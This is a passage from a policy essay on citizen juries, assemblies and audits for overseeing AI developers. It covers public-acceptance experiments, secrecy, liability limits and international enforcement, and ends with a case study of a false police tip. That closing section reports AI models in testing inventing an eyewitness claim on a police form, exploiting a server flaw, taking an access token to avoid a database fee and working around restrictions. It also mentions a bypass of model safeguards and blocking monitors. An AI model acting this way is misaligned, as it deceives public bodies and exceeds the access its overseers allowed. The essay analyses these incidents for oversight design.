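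Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the task. Lawmaking has no fixed boundaries, because money spent on one goal is not available for another, and somebody has to decide which problems come first. Bagg thinks even very able people would need years to form independent opinions on all this. Members who trained that long would become insiders, and the rest would rely on whoever framed the questions. Single-subject panels like Guerrero's don't solve the problem, because someone would still have to divide up the subjects and the money, and would do it out of public view. Combining a lot-drawn chamber with an elected one would help, but the lot-drawn members would probably side with the existing parties.

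Bagg proposes a much narrower form of oversight, in which "citizen oversight juries" would sit for a few days or weeks and decide whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public one in a particular decision. Service would be compulsory, which would largely remove the self-selection that skews volunteer panels. A legislature would define the standard of proof in advance, and advocates for each side would present the evidence, so that jurors did not depend on a supposedly neutral organiser. An outside group could bring a case, or a case could start automatically when an agency approved a large merger or defence contract. The jury could overturn the decision or send it to judges or experts for review.

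He adds that people can often recognise a violation of the public interest without agreeing on what the public interest is. Economists may disagree about the best way to auction broadcasting rights, but nobody thinks the auctioneer should take bribes from the bidders.

Bagg thinks a legislature drawn by lot would be less valuable than it looks, because organisers would manipulate it for as long as it existed, however well it was designed. If the danger lay only in getting the legislature started, a bold reformer might reasonably accept it. He therefore rejects the idea that these juries are just a cautious substitute for such a legislature.

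Bagg worries most that another body with the power to say no could block useful reforms. An AI jury that could only overturn approvals would have a different bias. Capture often shows in what a regulator fails to do, and a decision not to investigate produces no ruling to overturn. Outside groups would therefore also need the right to bring complaints about inaction.

### How the three tasks of AI oversight fit

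Judging a developer's past conduct fits Bagg's model best. A jury could decide whether a company had run the tests that its published framework promised before a release. The question has a yes or no answer and a written standard, and both sides have an interest in arguing it. But the standard would have to be clear, and companies currently write their own. OpenAI has already answered one accusation by calling its framework's wording ambiguous. The side arguing against the company would also need access to its records, or the jury would hear evidence from only one side.

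Jurors could judge whether a model's testers were independent. They might be asked, for example, whether an agency had chosen an evaluator that depended on the developer for its income, or had dropped a finding after the company complained. They are not suited to finding out what the model can do, because they cannot check technical results themselves.

It is harder to say who should decide how much risk to accept. The democratic case for drawing lots is strong here, but Bagg's objection also applies because the question is open-ended. A panel asked how much danger from cyberattacks is worth a faster search for new drugs would have to consider what else could speed up that search and what other countries would do. Narrowing the question to a choice between two limits would give much of the power to whoever wrote the limits. Lafont's and Bagg's arguments therefore both support letting a panel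 advise on the level of risk while an elected legislature sets it. A jury could then have real power to decide whether a company had exceeded that level.

### What people outside the panel accept

Researchers have tested acceptance mainly by asking people to react to invented decisions. People usually accept a decision they like however it was made, so the best test is how they react to one they dislike. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week, with higher taxes and fewer other benefits. Each person then read a story in which the decision went against their view.

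In a third of the stories, no citizens' assembly took part. In another third, an assembly also opposed the respondent's view, and the final decision followed its advice. In the rest, the assembly agreed with the respondent and was overruled. Parliament made the final decision in half the stories, and voters made it by referendum in the other half. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

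| | Change in fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly's advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly's advice overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

People found it easier to accept losing when both an assembly and parliament had decided against them than when parliament alone had. An assembly that was overruled, whether by parliament or by the voters, made the process seem somewhat fairer but did not make people noticeably more willing to accept the result. The gains from an assembly were mainly among people who distrusted politicians. A referendum did more than an assembly in every comparison.

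Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), cites a Belgian experiment in which a government did worse by ignoring a citizens' panel than by not convening one. About three-fifths of the 3,102 participants read about a panel of around 50 randomly chosen citizens who advised the Flemish government on spending €10 million on transport, and the rest read about a government that decided without a panel. On a seven-point fairness scale, a government that followed the advice scored 0.64 points higher than one that decided alone, and a government that ignored it scored 0.64 points lower. Following half the advice also seemed to lower support. Most of the evidence thus suggests that a government should not convene a panel on AI unless it is prepared to act on its advice.

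Germann's own experiment, with 1,308 people in Ireland, tested what happens when the panel does not match the population. Again the decision always went against the respondent. An assembly that mirrored the public raised both fairness and acceptance by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation. The gain fell by roughly half when university graduates, or people who disagreed with the respondent, were over-represented by 5 percentage points, and it disappeared when those who disagreed were over-represented by 20 points. The faction in the earlier example, with 8 per cent of the public and 30 per cent of the volunteers, would be over-represented by 22 points in a simple draw. A quota on attitudes to AI would therefore protect public acceptance as well as the balance of the panel.

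However, Pow's *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* found no overall effect of selection method on perceived legitimacy in Northern Ireland. Two British experiments in *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026) found more support for climate assemblies that deliberately recruited people from the groups a policy would affect than for purely random ones. People may accept an uneven panel if the organisers announce the imbalance and give a good reason for it. An AI panel could, for example, reserve seats for workers whose jobs a new model is likely to change.

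Goldberg and colleagues asked 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland to choose between pairs of hypothetical panels with different rules. Respondents liked the general idea, rating it 4.85 out of 7 on average. But they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel with binding powers than one that only gave advice, and 5.7 points more likely to choose one that included politicians. They also preferred larger panels and clear majorities. People who had served on a panel were more open to binding powers, but they made up less than 5 per cent of the sample.

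These effects are modest, and the experiments all concerned public policy, where a binding panel takes power from elected politicians. People might be more willing to let a panel bind a company. They might also care less about procedure when the panel wants to restrict a product they use every day.

In 2022 Luxembourg's government convened 100 people drawn by lot, who made 56 proposals on climate policy. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, surveyed 1,777 residents about five of the more demanding ones. People's willingness to accept a proposal depended most on whether they agreed with it. But among those who disagreed, people who thought such assemblies were fair were more willing to accept the proposals. This may partly reflect a general tendency to trust public institutions, since opinions of assemblies were not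 randomly assigned.

### What became of real recommendations

Ireland has the best record of turning assembly proposals into law. Its constitutional convention, which began in 2012, had 66 citizens drawn by lot and 33 politicians, according to Pilet et al. (2020). It recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. On the same day 73 per cent rejected its proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. A later assembly of only citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and 66.4 per cent of voters agreed in 2018. As Germann and colleagues note, the government never acted on a proposal for parliaments with fixed terms. In 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

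Irish opinion was already changing, so the assemblies did not necessarily cause the votes for same-sex marriage and abortion. But the assemblies gave politicians a reason to hold referendums on questions they had long avoided. Bagg thinks assemblies are best understood as a check on politicians' control of the agenda. The referendums also meet Lafont's objection, because no voter had to defer to the assembly. A country could not hold a referendum on every new AI model, but it could hold one on the law that gave a panel its powers.

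In 2019 the French government chose the 150 members of its climate convention by lot. France did not hold a referendum on the convention's 149 proposals. By one count, which Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53 per cent of them, weakened or changed 37 per cent, and adopted only about 15 proposals as written. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on unfiltered, so the convention produced the kind of disappointment that lowered support in the Belgian experiment. Other counts are more favourable to the government, depending on how much of a proposal must survive to count as adopted.

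Luxembourg's government set up a task force to review its assembly's 56 proposals. Many strengthened existing policies, and five became new measures in the national climate plan. Wider evidence is less encouraging. The title of a 2025 paper in Pfeffer's 2026 dissertation, *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, states that assemblies can lead to more ambitious climate policy, "but it's been rare".

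In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, which has fewer than 80,000 people, passed a decree to try to solve the problem of follow-up. The decree created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have served on earlier assemblies. They serve for 18 months, and a third leave every six months. The Council chooses subjects for new assemblies, whose members are also drawn by lot, and tracks what happens to their recommendations. Parliament has to debate each set of recommendations with assembly members and give reasons if it rejects any. The first assembly dealt with care for the sick and elderly.

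The Council cannot make parliament agree to a proposal, but a politician who ignores one has to do so publicly, in front of people whose job is to keep track of it. Much of this should be easier where residents can know their representatives personally. A similar council for AI could track whether a regulator had acted on each jury's verdict, which a jury could not do after it disbanded.

### Who holds the panel to account

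Voters can remove a politician and an employer can dismiss an inspector, but panel members who serve only once have nothing to lose by deciding carelessly. Athenian jurors could not be punished for their votes either. Landemore cites protections that do not depend on elections, including the lot and rotation, which make bribery harder, and the Athenian practices of vetting candidates and auditing officials at the end of their terms. A briber also has to win over the members of a lot-drawn body one at a time, instead of through a party leader.

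Most of these protect against corruption and do little about laziness or honest error. The audit also worked in Athens because councillors managed business for a year and could be asked how they had done it. A similar audit would make sense for a standing AI council that hired advisers and spent public money, but not for a juror who heard evidence for a week and cast one secret vote, since there would be nothing to audit.

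Correcting a jury's decision is more practical than punishing its members. A court could review the verdict, a legislature could override it if the legislature published its reasons, or a second jury could rehear the case. Suppose each jury has a 20 per cent chance of condemning a company that kept its promises and the same chance of clearing one that broke them. If a penalty requires both juries to agree, and their errors are independent, the chance of punishing an innocent company falls to 4 per cent, but the chance of letting a guilty one go rises to 36 per cent. Holding a second hearing only when the first vote is close would miss fewer violations than requiring one in every case.

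The government that created the panel should also remain answerable for it. Otherwise ministers could hand the panel a decision they feared, such as whether to restrict a popular product, and tell angry voters that the citizens had decided. If the law creating the panel expired every few years unless parliament renewed it, voters could regularly hold politicians responsible for how the panel had worked.

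The permanent staff need auditing most, because they choose the witnesses, write the questions and stay when the members leave. Members could rate the staff's fairness at the end of each case, as some assemblies already ask their members to do, but they may not notice that an important witness is missing. An outside auditor chosen by neither the staff nor the developers could review a random sample of cases and publish the list of witnesses the staff had turned away.

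## Speed, secrecy and irreversible harm

A panel that the public accepts can still meet too late, lack the evidence it needs or have no power over the company it judges. An AI model could also do damage so large that no later penalty would make up for it.

### Releases every few months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in early June. The table compares the time between these releases with the time several kinds of oversight take.

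| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Snohomish County's assembly, from the council's backing to the final report | About a year |
| Interval between the two Claude releases | About four months |
| METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Two to three months |
| METR's investigation of break-ins by Claude models | Eight weeks, which the parties can extend |
| Final audit of an Athenian official | 30 days |
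| Outside testing of GPT-5 before release | Two to three weeks |
| US order restricting Fable 5 | Days after release |

The eight weeks come from Anthropic's published terms. If an assembly as slow as Snohomish's had started work on Opus 4.6 the day it was released, the assembly would have reported about eight months after Fable 5 came out.

Most of that year went on preparation, since the members met for only three weekends. A government that drew its members in advance could give each new model a one-week hearing, which would add about 6 per cent to a four-month cycle. If five to eight developers each released a major model every four months, there would be 15 to 24 hearings a year. At 100 members per hearing, that would take up to 2,400 people and, at Snohomish's rate of one member for every 500 letters, about 1.2 million invitations. A national government could manage that, but the members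 could not start until the testers had finished.

Emergencies leave no time for even a week-long hearing. On 12 June, American officials ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. The company responded to the order by switching off both models for every customer. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). No assembly could have acted so fast, but one could have decided beforehand what kind of danger justifies such an order, how long the order may last and how soon officials must publish their reasons.

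The same approach works for ordinary releases. An assembly could decide that a company may not release a model that breaks into a well-defended network in more than 5 per cent of attempts. Officials would then only have to compare the test results with the limit. The rule would have to specify the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from such a model.

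Limits set in advance cannot cover dangers that nobody foresaw. The assembly could add a default rule that a release must wait 30 days if testers report a serious danger outside the existing limits. Officials would decide within that time whether to allow the release, and a later panel would review their reasons. Developers already accept some delay. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither had stopped. The limits should also expire after a year unless a new panel renews them, because a test that was hard for one model may be easy for the next.

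### Evidence that cannot be public

Some evidence about AI models is dangerous, such as a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and some is commercially valuable, such as a cheaper way to train models. Dangerous details often become safe to publish once somebody has fixed the flaw. Commercial secrets can last longer, but they justify withholding evidence from competitors, not from a panel that can keep it confidential.

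Secrecy can also protect people from embarrassment. In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, but it did not name the organisations that ran the sites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that the organisations had asked not to be named. Some were American government agencies, and residents cannot tell whether their own state or city was among them. Readers also cannot check the company's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

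California's civil grand juries keep their evidence secret but publish their conclusions. They hear witnesses in private, and a juror who reveals the evidence or how anyone voted commits a crime. With a judge's approval, a jury can publish evidence after removing anything that identifies a witness. Employees can therefore speak without their employer learning what they said, a protection that staff at an AI developer would also need.

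The public has to trust a grand jury's decision without hearing the evidence, which is difficult when people distrust whoever presented it. In November 2014 a grand jury in St Louis County, Missouri, decided not to charge the police officer who had shot Michael Brown, an unarmed black teenager. Many people already thought the prosecutor was too close to the police. He published the transcripts after the decision, but protests spread anyway. An AI jury would need a presenter who was independent of the developer and the regulator before the hearing began.

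Secrets are also harder to keep in a large group. If each member has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent with 100 members and 6 per cent with 12. A small jury is therefore better suited to cases that depend on dangerous details.

Governments usually prefer reviewers with security clearance. The five-member US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files. In January 2014 it reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis, and that it had found no case where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Readers could not see all the evidence, but the board's direct criticism of the government made it easier to believe. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its members, which left too few to make decisions.

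Security clearance would be a poor way to vet a panel drawn by lot. It can take months, and it would let officials decide which of the people drawn could serve. Officials might turn away people with debts or relatives abroad more often than others, so the panel would no longer match the population.

American criminal trials offer a better solution. Under a 1980 law, ordinary jurors can hear classified evidence without security clearance. The judge may replace a secret document with a summary, but only if it leaves the defendant able to make substantially the same defence. For an AI panel, cleared specialists could read the developer's files and write the summary, and a judge could check that it supports the same conclusions as the files. The developer could object to a disclosure but would not write the summary. The public would see the verdict, the summary and a list of what the judge had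 withheld, with a date for reconsidering each item. People would still have to trust the specialists and the judge, though not the company.

### Damage greater than the company can pay for

An audit after the fact deters wrongdoing only if the penalty is large enough. In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem. A judgment-proof defendant, one who cannot pay what a court orders, has too little reason to be careful because any loss beyond their assets falls on somebody else.

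Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion. An extra month of safety tests would cost it $250 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The tests would save the public $1 billion on average (0.001 × $1 trillion), so the company ought to run them. But a court could take no more than the company's $50 billion. Skipping the tests therefore adds only $50 million to its expected losses (0.001 × $50 billion) and saves it $250 million.

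The company pays only if the disaster happens, so the chance of a penalty is at most one in a thousand. The penalty would have to exceed $250 billion, five times everything the company owns, to outweigh the savings and deter the company. The table shows how the gap grows with the size of the disaster.

| Cost of the disaster | Value of the tests to the public | Most that the threat of liability would lead the company to spend on them |
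|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million |

Companies have other reasons to be careful. Their executives would be exposed to the disaster too, and customers might leave after a much smaller one. The problem is also less severe for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars, than for a developer whose main asset is a model that nobody would want after the disaster. But compensation cannot reverse deaths, even if the company can pay it.

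One reply is to punish the conduct without waiting for harm, since an auditor can discover that a company skipped its tests even if nothing went wrong. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with revenue of $20 billion is $600 million. A 50% chance of paying that amounts to an expected fine of $300 million, which would outweigh the $250 million that this company saves by skipping the tests.

A bond secures money in advance. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post a bond before they dig, so that the state can restore the land if they don't. An AI developer could deposit $600 million and lose it if it broke its safety commitments. If the company could otherwise earn 5 per cent on that money, the bond would cost it $30 million a year, which is a small sum for a large developer but could keep out a new one. A bond can't exceed what the company can raise, so it is better for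 enforcing conduct than for compensating victims.

Insurance can pay out more than a company owns, and insurers have a reason to inspect their clients because their own money is at risk. Shavell pointed out that companies with few assets have little reason to buy full cover, since much of it would compensate victims they couldn't pay themselves, so governments may have to make insurance compulsory. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion per accident, and the law limits the operators' liability to that amount. No insurer could promise to pay $1 trillion, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

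Only approval in advance, which regulators already require before companies can sell new medicines, can prevent harm too great for anyone to compensate. Requiring approval risks holding back harmless models. Approval at release would also come too late if a model caused harm while it was still inside the company, so a developer would need approval before giving a powerful model to its own staff.

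### Developers in other countries

An overseer may want to examine a developer in another country. A British jury could question Britain's AI Security Institute about the test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people, but it would need help from American courts to get documents from Anthropic. Australia has a similar problem, because agents run by OpenAI broke into some Australian government websites (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

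A country can set conditions for selling a model in its territory, as the EU does, but its influence depends on the size of its market. If the country provides 2 per cent of a developer's $20 billion annual revenue, the developer would lose at most $400 million a year by leaving. The country's websites would still be exposed after the developer left, because an agent can reach them from servers abroad.

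The United States has far more power over the companies because most of them are American. Its order in June led Anthropic to cut off customers worldwide, who had no vote for the officials who issued it. But a government with power over a company may not use it. In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

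Landemore and Tang note that the US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage. A global assembly could represent everyone and act as a witness between the two, but without courts, police or taxes it couldn't make either comply.

The best reply is for states to enforce a shared standard at their own borders. Countries agree on aviation standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that cannot ground an aircraft. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries' regulators meet those standards, and airlines from countries that fail the check cannot add flights to the United States. A global panel could set a limit on risk, and countries with large markets could refuse any model whose home regulator did not apply that limit. This would put pressure on developers that wanted foreign customers, but it would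 do little about those that sold only at home or published models for anyone to download and run.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. An automated Anthropic test had it invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

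Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, buy things or send destructive input, among other limits, but its instructions left the model free to submit forms. The site marked Claude's false tip as spam, and the tip never reached detectives. The police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

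According to ABC News, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic's own report says it told them on 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, but nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. California's law almost certainly did not apply, because its definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. It gives developers 15 days after discovering such an incident to report it, so Anthropic would have met the deadline if the law had applied.

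The October report also describes models that got around obstacles. One used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. Another took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it should stop.

**A citizens' assembly** does not read a company's logs, so it would not have found the tip, but it might have prevented it by setting a rule beforehand. The Snohomish members wanted the county to tell residents when AI had answered their emails, so lay people do think about machines that pass as human in dealings with government. A rule that AI must never contact a public service as if it were a person would have covered the police form. The members would probably not have thought of access tokens or server flaws, though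 a general ban on getting around restrictions would have covered both. An assembly that started work only after Anthropic's report of 9 October and took as long as Snohomish's would not report until autumn 2027.

A rotating panel of specialists could have found the tip within weeks if its members had been able to search the company's records. A new member might well have asked which tests had access to live websites and who was reading the results. A panel that saw only what developers chose to report would have learned of the tip only when the public did. The EU's expert panel held its special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report and 83 days after the model sent the tip.

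Access alone would not have been enough, because there are too many records to read. In its search for break-ins, Anthropic narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, then had Claude review those. Reading those 9.2 million at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work. The tip did not come to light until 19 days after Anthropic published the results, either because the search did not cover that test or because a false message did not look like a break-in. A panel would have needed its own search tools, and a member would have had to think of looking for messages to public bodies.

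An audit about every 36 days, like the Athenian Council's, would have reached the July records by late August, about a month before Anthropic found the tip. But an auditor who checked the model's conduct against its instructions would have found no breach, because the instructions allowed it to submit forms. The audit would have been more likely to catch the database query, where the model avoided an obvious fee. Auditors could also have established whether Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October, and could have asked each affected organisation whether the impact really was minimal.

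Sortition, rotation and audit all depend on records that the company keeps, and companies differ in what they volunteer. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Transluce does such verification itself, but the Google case supports his point.

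Only an automatic block could have stopped the model's tip to the police that night. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program, in place by the end of August, that ended a test if a model tried to escape it or unexpectedly reached the internet. The program would probably have ignored the police form, because this test sent the model to real webpages on purpose. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built new blocking tools. When it tried the tools on the cases in the October report, they blocked every one, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Outside auditors could learn more by inventing new cases without telling the company and counting how many got through.
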